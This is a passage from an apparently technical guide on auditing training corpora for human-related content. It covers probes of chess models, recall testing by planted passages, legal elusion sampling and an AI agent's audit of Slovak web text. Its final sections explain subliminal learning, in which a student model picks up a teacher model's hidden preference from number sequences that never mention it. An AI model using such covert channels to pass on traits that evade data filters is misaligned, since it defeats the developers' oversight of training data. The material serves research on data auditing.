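Later work has mostly used models that receive the player's rating as an input. Studying these models can't show that a model infers skill unprompted, but it can show how a model uses the rating it is given. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders when its rating input is low and finds the best move when the input is high. The researchers trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly varied with the rating.

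So the model still represents the threat when it plays like a novice who has missed it. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept raised it to 42.7 per cent, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent. An auditor who repeats Karvonen's experiment should include a similar random control to measure how much any change of the same kind would achieve.

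The result is a reason not to judge what a model has learned about people by its answers alone. A model that answers poorly may have learned more, and a probe or a little retraining may bring it out.

According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Maia-3 mixes two learned lists of 128 numbers, one for weak play and one for strong, in proportions set by the rating. At 1500, the mixture is 70 per cent weak and 30 per cent strong. Skill lies along a straight line in Maia-3 by design, whereas a roughly straight direction for skill appeared in Karvonen's model without anyone designing it.

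### Facts that no single record states

Karvonen's model estimates a player's skill from the game in its prompt. It retains from training how players of different strengths tend to play, not facts about any one person. But a model might also combine hints from thousands of records during training and store the result. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do this.

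In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between five hidden cities and other places at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training text referred to each hidden city only by a label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each had about 5,000 examples, none of which was enough to identify the city alone. When the team then asked which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. The models did not write out any reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the distances.

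In another experiment, closer to behavioural data, the team trained models on single flips of biased coins, which resemble single choices by a person with a certain tendency. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models often gave wrong answers about the bias. But they consistently assigned a higher probability to "0.8" after training on the 80 per cent coin, and that probability was enough to classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 correctly.

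The ability was unreliable. Models failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples of inputs and outputs. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, models did better than chance at identifying them, but still poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 throughout. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. They also note that they built their datasets for these tests, whereas the hints in an ordinary corpus are buried among irrelevant documents.

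Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models had almost no ability to combine facts learned in training to infer new ones. They invented people and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on facts such as one person's birth year and a statement that a second person was born in the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5 per cent of the time, the same as guessing among twenty years. It also scored close to chance on five other tasks of this kind, even when the two facts were next to each other in the training data. With both facts in the prompt, it scored between 85 and 100 per cent on all six tasks.

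The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues asked a model to retrieve two separate facts and combine them. Treutlein and colleagues gave it thousands of observations that all depended on one hidden quantity, and estimating that quantity made each observation easier to predict. Behavioural data is usually more like the second task. A person with ten thousand purchases recorded under one customer number is much like City 50337. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither is a good guide to what a current model could infer.

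GPT-3.5 could name Paris because its training data included text about Paris, but a domain-restricted model trained only on physics and chess might estimate a player's strength or a customer's caution without having the words to describe it. Questioning the model would not reveal these estimates, so the auditor needs a probe.

### Has such a model begun to model people?

Suppose the developer trains a model on human chess games and a probe finds that it represents player skill. On one reading, the model has begun to model people, because it infers a hidden property of a person from their behaviour and uses it to predict what they will do next. On another, it has learned only how strong a player is, whether human or machine, and nothing about beliefs or feelings. If so, the games may be fairly harmless.

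Karvonen's results fit the second reading quite well. His probe classified the randomised games as low skill although nobody had chosen their first 20 moves, so it seems to detect bad play, whatever the cause. The probe's label was a rating, and the measured effect was on winning. Human chess concepts inside a model don't prove much either. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes found many of them in AlphaZero, an engine that learned only by playing against itself.

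Human mistakes differ from those of a weak machine. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that Maia predicts human chess moves much more accurately than strong engines weakened to a human level. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves recommended by Maia and by Leela, an engine that plays to win, in positions where they disagreed. Maia showed most of the documented human biases that the researchers examined, with at least one exception. People tend to prefer advancing, but Maia did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did. A network that predicts human moves this well must have learned some things that are true of people and not of players in general, but that falls far short of knowing what anyone believes or feels. Maia is also probably a better imitator than a general model would be, because its designers trained it to imitate people at particular ratings.

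A control could separate the two readings. Researchers would train the same network twice, once on human games and once on games between engines of varied strength, then run the same skill probes on both. Karvonen's study doesn't include an engine-trained model. The engines would need ratings on the same scale as the people. The researchers would also have to weaken the engines in several ways, such as limiting their search or adding random moves, because with only one method the probe might learn to recognise that method instead of skill.

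If the probe worked equally well on both networks, that would show that a model can learn to estimate skill without any human data, but not that the human-trained network had learned nothing more. To show that, the researchers would have to swap the games, as in this table.

| Test | Result that suggests playing strength only | Result that suggests something about people |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the human-trained network and its skill probe to engine games | Ratings are about right | Ratings are wrong in a consistent way |
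| Probe both networks for whether a person or an engine of equal strength is playing | Both do about equally well | The human-trained network does clearly better |
| Probe the human-trained network for which of two equally strong people is playing | Close to the untrained baseline | Well above it |

The last test is the easiest of the three to run because it needs no engine games. The results of McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that it might well succeed, but they trained their network to tell players apart, and a model trained only to predict moves may not learn such small differences.

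The answer matters to a developer mainly because of what the model could do with the knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a system that can predict what its human inspectors will approve of. Estimating chess skill is far from that ability, but knowing in general which mistakes people fail to notice is somewhat closer, even if the model learned it from a game. Nobody has measured whether such knowledge carries over from chess to anything else, so a strict developer has a reason to treat human games as human-related content, though a more relaxed one can reasonably keep them.

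### Using probes in an audit

The probe test is practical for a small model trained only on the behavioural stratum. Karvonen's larger model took 38 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. His 16 million games came to 6.5 billion characters, or about 400 per game. If a token covers two characters, the 2 billion tokens of behavioural data in the invented corpus could hold 10 million games of that length. A larger model trained on the whole corpus may learn more than the small one.

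An auditor who has trained the small model can proceed as follows:

1. Collect labels for some of the people, such as ratings or account numbers, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Train a linear probe for each label on every layer, and test it on people who did not appear in its training set.
3. Repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network, and again with the labels shuffled at random.
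4. If the trained network does clearly better, change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the predictions change as expected. Random directions of the same size serve as a control.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces failed, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form or perhaps not at all. Linear probes succeeded when other researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. An auditor should therefore try several versions of each label. For skill, these could include the player's rating, the rating gap between the two players, and how often the player has blundered so far.

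Probes can also find only what the auditor has labels for. Karvonen could test for skill because Lichess publishes ratings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not check whether the lists of numbers representing their players reflected gender or nationality, because the public data doesn't include either. Volunteers could fill part of this gap by sharing their games and answering a short questionnaire. A few thousand would be enough for a first probe, though volunteers may not play like other players.

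## Testing how much the audit missed

The auditor now has a list of flagged passages from every stratum but does not know how many passages the tools missed. To find out, the auditor can plant passages about people in the corpus and count how many the audit finds, read a random sample of what the audit did not flag, or train small models and test what they have learned about people. Planting is usually the place to start, because it gives a recall figure for each stratum and shows which step of the audit failed.

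### Planting known passages

The auditor collects a few hundred passages about people and converts each one into every form the corpus contains. "My mother is a nurse" becomes a Finnish sentence, a Russian sentence typed in Latin letters, a base64 string and a line on a scanned page. It also becomes the table row `M,2221`, where M means mother and 2221 is the international occupation code for nurses. Because the content stays the same, any differences in recall between strata must come from the form.

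The auditor then inserts the passages into a copy of the corpus before text extraction and reruns the audit unchanged. Recall in a stratum is the share of passages planted there that the audit flags. At 40 per cent recall, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 400 planted passages and about 10 with 100.

Auditors who adjust the tools after seeing the results should measure recall on a fresh set of plants. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) derives statistical guarantees for filters of this kind, and all of them depend on fixing the filter and the test before anyone looks at the test labels.

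The audit may also flag a document for something that was already in it, and the plant would then be wrongly counted as found. Running the audit on the same documents without the plants shows how often this happens. The copy with the plants must stay out of the training data.

Logging the step at which each planted document was lost helps the auditor decide what to fix. Suppose an audit flags 200 of 400 planted scans. Of the 200 it missed, the software skipped 60, OCR garbled 80, and the classifier received correct text for 60 but scored them too low. A perfect classifier would raise recall only from 50 to 65 per cent, so the auditor should repair the OCR first.

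### Making the plants realistic

Planted passages tend to be easier to find than real content, because their writers are thinking about people and mention them explicitly. For example, "My mother is a nurse" names a relation and a job. A real letter might include "She was on nights again, so I did the packed lunches", which gives a model at least as much information about family life but contains few words that would be on a keyword list. If all the planted passages resemble the first sentence, measured recall will be too high.

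Passages that somebody found by reading at random are a better source of realistic plants than text the audit has already flagged. Using flagged text repeats the problem with the recall test by O'Brien and colleagues, whose web documents had all matched their keyword list. There won't be many randomly found passages at first, but the reading test described below supplies more for the next round.

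Each form also needs its own kind of roughness:

- **Other languages:** Native speakers rewrite the passages as they would say them, since machine translations are often tidier than real letters. Romanised versions should include the inconsistent spellings people use.
- **Encoded text:** The strings vary in length, some break across lines, and they sit among keys and image data.
- **Scans:** The auditor prints the pages, photocopies them and scans them slightly crooked, with some in two columns.
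- **Tables:** Some have clear column names, some have names like `c1`, and some have no header at all.

A plant at the top of a short file is easy to find, so most plants should go where people are usually mentioned, such as the acknowledgements of a long paper or row 4,000 of a notes column. Whoever maintains the keyword list shouldn't write the plants, because they will think of the same words for both.

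Even carefully made planted examples rest on a guess about what the real content is like, so I would treat recall on them as an upper estimate unless reading a random sample gives a similar figure.

### Recall by stratum in the invented corpus

To turn recall into an amount of missed text, the auditor needs to know how much the audit flagged correctly. This is the amount flagged multiplied by precision, which comes from reading a sample of the flagged passages. If F is the correctly flagged amount and R is recall, the stratum holds about F/R of human-related content, and the audit missed

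F/R − F

The next table applies this to the invented corpus of 100 billion tokens. All the figures are invented. F and the last two columns are in millions of tokens.

| Stratum | Correctly flagged (F) | Recall (R) | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 40 | 0.95 | 42.1 | 2.1 |
| Prose in other languages | 2 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Scans and images | 3 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
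| Tables and logs | 1.2 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| All four | 46.2 | 0.81 | 57.1 | 10.9 |

An auditor who tested only the English prose would report 95 per cent recall. Recall across all four strata is 81 per cent, and about 10.9 million tokens of missed human-related content remain. Of these, 8.8 million are in other languages, scans and tables, although those three strata make up only 17 per cent of the corpus.

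Pooling the 400 plants from each of the four strata would give a detection rate of 54 per cent, because the small strata would count as much as English prose. Neither 54 nor 81 per cent shows in which strata the audit misses the most plants.

The estimates are least reliable where recall is lowest. If the planted examples in tables were too easy to find and real recall there is 0.15 rather than 0.30, the estimated amount missed rises from 2.8 to 6.8 million tokens. Lowering recall in English prose from 0.95 to 0.90 adds only about 2.3 million tokens.

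Encoded text isn't in the table because the English-only audit found none of the encoded plants and flagged nothing. F/R is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the human-related content could be anything from none to the whole stratum. To estimate it, the auditor has to decode the strings and read a sample of the results. If the stratum decodes to 23 million words and 5 of 500 randomly chosen passages concern people, it holds very roughly 230,000 words about people.

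Behavioural data has no recall in this sense either, because an auditor can't plant a statement such as "My mother is a nurse" as a chess move. For this stratum, the auditor instead reports the results of the prediction and probe tests.

### Reading what the audit did not flag

Lawyers have used random samples to check document searches for years. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and lawyers often use software to select which documents people read. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, dates the first formal approval of this practice by a US court to 2012 and lists the elusion test as a common way to check the result. In this test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software labelled irrelevant and count how many are relevant.

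The share they find is called the elusion rate, and it can be low even when the software has missed much of the relevant material. In an example from EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), the software finds 80,000 of a collection's 100,000 relevant documents. The other 20,000 are among 800,000 rejected documents, so elusion is only 2.5 per cent although the software missed a fifth of the relevant documents. The gap between these two figures is wider when relevant material is rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if 1 per cent of a corpus is relevant and an audit shows that the missed part is at most 0.5 per cent of the corpus, recall could still be as low as 50 per cent.

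#### How many passages to read

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the flagged documents alone can't put a useful limit on how much a filter missed, so someone has to read documents from the unflagged pool. They also prove that to rule out m missed items among N unflagged ones, any valid audit requires reading on the order of N/m items, even if each item is chosen based on what the earlier ones showed.

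If a reader checks n random passages and finds none that the audit missed, the true share of missed passages is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the audit missed fewer than m of N passages, the reader therefore needs to check roughly 3N/m random passages and find no misses.

If each passage in the invented corpus is 100 tokens long, the stratum for other languages has about 40 million passages, and the 3 million missed tokens make up 30,000 of those passages, or one in 1,333. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, the size needed to estimate elusion with a 2 per cent margin of error at 95 per cent confidence. A sample of that size from this stratum would contain fewer than two missed passages on average and would have about a one-in-six chance of containing none.

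If the sample contained none, the auditor could conclude only that the audit had missed at most 50,000 passages, or 5 million tokens. Since the audit correctly flagged 2 million tokens, recall might be as low as 29 per cent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes a similar complaint about the legal industry, where quoting a sample's margin of error makes the recall estimate seem equally precise.

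Showing that recall is at least 90 per cent would require reading about 54,000 clean passages. At 10 seconds each, this would take people who know the languages 150 hours. In this example, the reader would find about 40 missed passages, which is too many to meet the 90 per cent target but gives a fairly good estimate of the amount missed. The count also helps check the plants. If the reader found 90 missed passages instead, the plants were probably too easy.

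English prose is much harder to test this way. Missed passages make up only one in 38,000 there, so someone would have to read about 1.5 million to find 40. A large language model could read that many and pass the likely ones to a person, but the sample would then leave out whatever the model misses. Planted passages are the more practical test for English.

#### Which pile to sample

An elusion test can also go wrong by sampling too few kinds of document. In many legal reviews, software picks documents for reviewers to read, and they reject some relevant ones by mistake. A sample drawn only from unread documents can't detect these mistakes.

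ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented case with 5 million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant, according to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread pile gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76 per cent. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000/605,000, or 37 per cent. The article's author works for a company that sells services in this field and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But similar gaps have appeared in real cases. ACEDS cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample put recall at 100 per cent and a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64 per cent.

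Express Scripts, a defendant in a US case about insulin prices, wanted its elusion sample to exclude documents that had been through quality control. In April 2025, the judge was concerned that this would make the recall figure unreliable and ordered sampling from the full set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025).

A corpus audit sorts documents into the same three groups: those it flagged, those the keyword list escalated but the classifier cleared, and those that never reached the classifier. The second group is worth sampling separately because O'Brien and colleagues put documents of this kind back into their training mix.

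Lawyers usually accept lower recall than a strict developer would want, because the standard in a lawsuit is reasonable effort at a proportionate cost. EDRM/Duke Law says that 75 to 85 per cent has been a good balance in many cases, and Express Scripts agreed to aim for at least 70 per cent. Human labels are also an imperfect reference. EDRM/Duke Law mentions studies in which reviewers disagreed on as many as half of the documents they identified as relevant, so it is worth having two people label part of the sample independently.

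#### Files that text classifiers can't judge

The legal guidelines also warn against running text classifiers on everything. EDRM/Duke Law lists material on which they may work badly:

- database exports with little natural language
- paper documents with poor OCR
- audio, video and images
- chat and social media data stored in databases
- calendar invitations with little text
- documents in other languages, which may need separate training examples

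Torys' *I, Robot-Reviewer?*, a law firm's account of document review, likewise excludes documents with many numbers or images. These lists cover most of the kinds of data that an English-only corpus audit handles badly, but not encoded text.

The guidelines treat files the classifier couldn't judge as unfinished work rather than as irrelevant. EDRM/Duke Law tells teams to track every document they exclude and, if necessary, review it another way. Guruli suggests bulk tagging, sampling or targeted reading, and adds that lawyers must be able to explain why they set a document aside. A corpus auditor can apply the same rule by counting these files as unaudited rather than clean.

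### Training small models with and without a stratum

Plants and random reading measure how much human-related content is left, but not whether a model learns anything from it. To test that, the auditor can train small models on different versions of the corpus. For a given stratum, three versions are useful:

- the whole corpus
- the corpus with that stratum replaced by text known to be free of people, so that the amount of training stays the same
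- the corpus with only the flagged parts of the stratum replaced in the same way

If models trained on the last version show as much knowledge about people as models trained on the whole corpus, and more than models trained without the stratum, the audit has missed the parts of the stratum that supply that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used this type of comparison to test their biology filter.

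Small models often score close to chance on multiple-choice questions, so it is better to measure how much probability they assign to unseen text about people. The auditor should also measure this on unseen science text, because a model trained without the Finnish papers may simply be worse at Finnish. For behavioural data, linear probes for skill or age are a better measure.

The test takes a moderate amount of compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 100-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over eight hours. Training three versions with three random seeds each would take about 75 hours per stratum. The repeats are necessary because models trained on identical data with different seeds also differ slightly.

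Sensitivity is a bigger problem than cost. In the invented corpus of 100 billion tokens, the audit missed 3 million tokens of text in other languages, which is probably too little to have a measurable effect on a small model. It might still have one on a larger model trained for longer. The comparison can also miss content that appears in two strata, since removing one stratum leaves the copy in the other.

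To help interpret a null result, the auditor can add biographies of invented people to the stratum in increasing amounts and find the smallest amount that changes the models' scores. If adding 50 million tokens of biographies makes no difference, then finding no effect from the real stratum is little evidence that the audit didn't miss 3 million tokens. The comparison is therefore most useful for behavioural data and tables of personal records, where much of the stratum may be informative about people.

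### An agent's audit of Slovak web text

Reading samples and writing new checks take a lot of expert time. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tested whether an AI agent could do part of this work. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 access to the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2. The agent could count and search freely but read at most 300 documents per run. They told it to find systematic defects without naming any.

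The agent had to express each finding as a check, a database query that selects the affected documents. Three runs, costing between $2.21 and $2.84 each, produced seven distinct checks. A native Slovak speaker then labelled documents from each check without knowing which one had selected them. A document counted as defective if it wasn't properly Slovak or was unusable junk.

| What the check selects | Share of corpus | Documents labelled | Defective |
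|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on two free hosting services | 5.32% | 19 | 74% |
| Pages with three or more matches on a profanity list | 0.39% | 19 | 84% |
| Adult spam stuffed with keywords | 0.36% | 12 | 83% |
| Pages on hosts beginning "slo." | 0.28% | 14 | 7% |
| Adult pages built to attract search traffic | 0.20% | 20 | 100% |
| Pages that three language identifiers all call Czech | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
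| Other Czech text labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |

Two of the 25 documents in a random control sample were defective. The largest find was a content farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, which contained 12.3 per cent of the words in the corpus. The usual filters were unlikely to catch it because it had high language scores and no near-duplicates.

#### Where the speaker was needed

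The agent reported the "slo." pages as a farm of machine-translated pages. The speaker found only 1 of 14 defective, no more than in the random sample, so the researchers kept the check but marked it as unconfirmed. Without a speaker, they would have had no good reason to doubt the agent's report.

Czech also needed human judgement, because it is so close to Slovak that some sentences are correct in both. Šuppa and colleagues tested their rule, which requires three language identifiers to agree, on a set of deliberately difficult sentences. Among sentences that were correct in only one of the two languages, the rule labelled 257 as Czech, and 256 of those labels were right. But it also labelled as Czech 28.5 per cent of the sentences that were equally good in both languages.

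The human check was also limited, because one person labelled 255 documents and the researchers clarified their definition of junk partway through. With only one labeller, there is no measure of how often two speakers would disagree. Deciding whether Finnish or Slovak text is human-related would also involve borderline cases, and having a second speaker label the same text would show how many there are.

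#### What the agent added

The same model did at least as well without any tools. When Šuppa and colleagues showed it 300 documents with low language scores, it proposed four checks that the human labels supported, while each agent run proposed two or three such checks and cost more than twice as much. The agent's advantage was that it measured exactly how many documents each check selected and left an explanation of the problem.

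The finished checks scan the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds because they use only information the corpus builders had already computed, such as language scores and profanity counts. An auditor could therefore rerun checks like these on every new version of a corpus, whereas having the model classify every document would cost about $12,000 to $90,000 each time.

The study is less helpful for measuring recall. The labels show how many of the selected documents are defective, but Šuppa and colleagues say they don't know how much of any problem their checks catch. The agent also looked for defects in general. An auditor could ask it to look for people instead, but would still need to plant examples or read random documents to find out what it missed.

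Their software reports when it can't run a check, which is a feature worth copying. When they ran it on a version of the corpus that lacked some of the language and profanity columns, it marked five of the seven checks as unmeasurable. A simpler program would have found zero matches and passed those checks.

### What to report for each stratum

An audit report needs a separate entry for every stratum, including those where a test wasn't possible. Here is an invented entry for the prose in other languages:

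| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus version and size | Final training version, 4 billion tokens |
| Languages | 31 identified, with the amount of text in each and the amount left unlabelled |
| Tools | Names, versions and cut-offs of the language identifier and classifier |
| Flagged | 2.5 million tokens, of which 80% concerned people in a checked sample |
| Planted passages | 400, rewritten by native speakers; the audit found 160 (recall 0.40, range 0.35 to 0.45) |
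| Unflagged passages read | 54,000, of which 41 concerned people |
| Estimated missed | 3 million tokens (2.2 to 4.1 million, from the reading) |
| Readers | Speakers of 12 of the languages; machine translation for the rest |
| Small-model comparison | Not done |
| Not audited | 3,000 files that would not open |

The report should begin by defining human-related content, since every number depends on that definition. Each entry should include a few examples of missed passages, because lawyers have found that the count alone can mislead. EDRM/Duke Law suggests that a recall of 80 per cent may be enough if the missed documents are of little value, but not if they contain key evidence. Similarly, for a domain-restricted model, missing forty author affiliations would matter less than missing forty family letters.

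For encoded text, the entry should give the share of strings that decoded and what a sample of the decoded strings contained. For behavioural data, it should list the traits tested, the accuracy of the probes on trained and untrained networks, and any traits the auditor had no labels for. Where nobody ran a test, the entry should read "not measured" rather than "0".

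## Deciding what to remove, replace or keep

The developer has five choices for each find in the audit report:

| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole stratum | Removes missed content along with the finds | Loses the most science |
| Drop the document | Needs no judgement about which lines matter | Leaves the documents the audit missed |
| Strip the human fields or passages | Keeps nearly all the science | Works only if the content has clear boundaries |
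| Replace the data with machine-generated data | Keeps the subject without the people | May bring in traces of the generator |
| Keep it and record why | Loses no data | The model learns from it |

The right choice depends partly on recall. In the invented corpus, recall was 40 per cent in the stratum for other languages, so deleting only the flagged text would leave 60 per cent of the human-related content. Dropping the whole stratum would remove all of it, but would shrink the corpus by 4 billion tokens, or 4 per cent. For English prose, recall was 95 per cent, and dropping the stratum would leave hardly anything to train on. Small strata with low recall are therefore the best candidates for dropping. A developer who needs the Finnish papers can instead improve the tools and repeat the audit.

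If the developer keeps material that an audit found, they should record how much there is, where it is and who decided to keep it. Anyone who later discovers that the model outputs information about people can then check whether it came from that material.

### Scanned papers and instrument logs

Most physics papers thank someone, so dropping every paper that mentions a person would remove most of the physics. It makes more sense to cut the author names, acknowledgements, biographies and reference list, and to discard photographs while keeping the OCR text. Software can find these parts by their headings, without having to recognise mentions of people in the text. If OCR has garbled the headings, the developer should drop the paper, because the audit's recall on such a scan is probably poor. The name in "Schrödinger equation" can stay, with a note in the record.

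Instrument logs are easier to strip. Take an invented line:

`2019-03-04 23:34 T=291.4 operator=anna note="pump noisy again, going home"`

The developer can keep the temperature, which is the scientific data, and remove the operator and note fields. Replacing "anna" with a code such as "operator 7" isn't enough, because the code still links all of Anna's shifts. The time also shows when Anna works, so the developer can convert it to seconds since the start of the measurement.

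Some traces of the operator may survive stripping, such as gaps at weekends or a habit of running the pump hot. The auditor can check for them by testing whether software can identify the operator from the stripped records. If it does no better than always naming the most frequent operator, the stripping has probably worked. Simulated data could replace the log altogether, but it usually lacks the faults and noise of a real instrument.

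### Why stripping isn't enough for chess

Removing names and ratings from a chess database leaves the moves, which are the human-related content. Karvonen's model learned to estimate players' skill without being given their ratings. A developer who doesn't need chess can drop the games, and one who is less concerned about human-related content can keep them and record the decision. A developer who wants chess data without that content needs games played only by computers.

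Such games are easy to get. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself during training (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). Leela Chess Zero follows the same principles and is open source, so a developer can generate as many games with it as the corpus needs. One of Leela's networks plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

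In an intermediate case, an engine labels positions from human games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first known as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). Stockfish 16 then estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. A model trained to predict these estimates reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against human players.

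| Data | Who chose the positions | Who chose the moves or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | People | People |
| Human positions with engine labels | People | An engine |
| Self-play | An engine | An engine |

The processing in the middle row removes a lot of information about people. The training target is the engine's estimate, so the model never has to predict what a person would play. Ruoss and colleagues also discarded duplicate positions and shuffled the rest, so the model can't follow one player through a game. But people still determined which positions appear. For example, a position where White has lost a queen for nothing by move six is there because somebody blundered. When the team drew positions from new games, 14.7 per cent were already in the training set. Most of these repeats came from early in the game, when players often choose popular openings.

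How much of this a model learns depends on how the developer trains it. Ruoss and colleagues trained their model to predict only the estimate for a given position and move. A language model trained on the same records as part of a text corpus would normally learn to predict every token, including those that describe the board. Learning which positions people reach would then reduce its training loss. The developer could prevent this by excluding the board tokens from the loss or by taking the positions from self-play.

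Self-play can also reintroduce human choices. Two engines that always pick their best move will repeat the same game, so they need a source of variety. For their tournament between engines, Ruoss and colleagues started games from the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, a catalogue of openings that people play. A developer should start games with random legal moves instead, or let the engine choose at random among good moves. The choice of engine also matters a little, because Stockfish 16's network learned from the estimates of an earlier version that used human rules of thumb, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games.

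Avoiding human games in training doesn't seem to reduce playing strength much. In the tournament, Leela with search scored 2858, AlphaZero with search 2470, and the largest model trained on labelled human positions 2299. The comparison is rough, because that last model doesn't search and the three systems differ in other ways.

### What generated data can bring with it

Generated prose is riskier than generated chess. If a developer asks a language model to rewrite physics papers without the acknowledgements, or to write new textbook problems, the model may add people nobody asked for, such as a student named Anna who pushes a cart up a slope, because it learned from human text. It may also refer to itself as an AI, which matters if the model trained on this text is supposed to learn little about AI systems. The auditor can check for both by running the usual tools on the generated text.

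Those tools would not find everything. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
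3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which is a copy of the same original model without the instruction, trains on the remaining numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student often names cats much more than before. Training on any numbers could change a model's answers, so experiments need a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used such controls and found the effect in every task it tested, including eight new ones.

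#### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average (as stated in Chauhan and Shah, 2026, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*).

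A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights are the shared starting weights plus a small change t. On some input, this changes the outputs by about Jt, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change by

s = ηJᵀJt

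and the overlap between the two changes is

t · s = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The student's update can't have a negative overlap with the teacher's, whatever the input is about, so training on number sequences can pull the student towards a teacher that loves cats. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the teacher's update, and the argument would fail. The result covers one small training step and does not guarantee that any particular preference transfers.

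Chauhan and Shah tested the condition on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with three spare outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student trained on random noise to match only the teacher's spare outputs, yet it recognised 54.3 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When they trained the teacher with a much higher learning rate, its weights moved further from the starting weights it shared with the student. The teacher still recognised 94.8 per cent of digits, but the student fell to 10.4 per cent.

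#### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning in language models comes from LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. In the cat experiment with Qwen2.5, the student named cats in 9.5 per cent of answers before training. After training, it did so in 10.7 per cent at rank 2, 39.0 per cent at rank 8 and 1.4 per cent at rank 128. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

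The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't study the strongest published results, which came from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

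The main objection to those experiments is that they used the same learning rate at every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent. Other ways of restraining training, such as penalties on large weight changes, also strengthened transfer, so LoRA isn't the only cause. Adding unique examples strengthened it too, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank 2.

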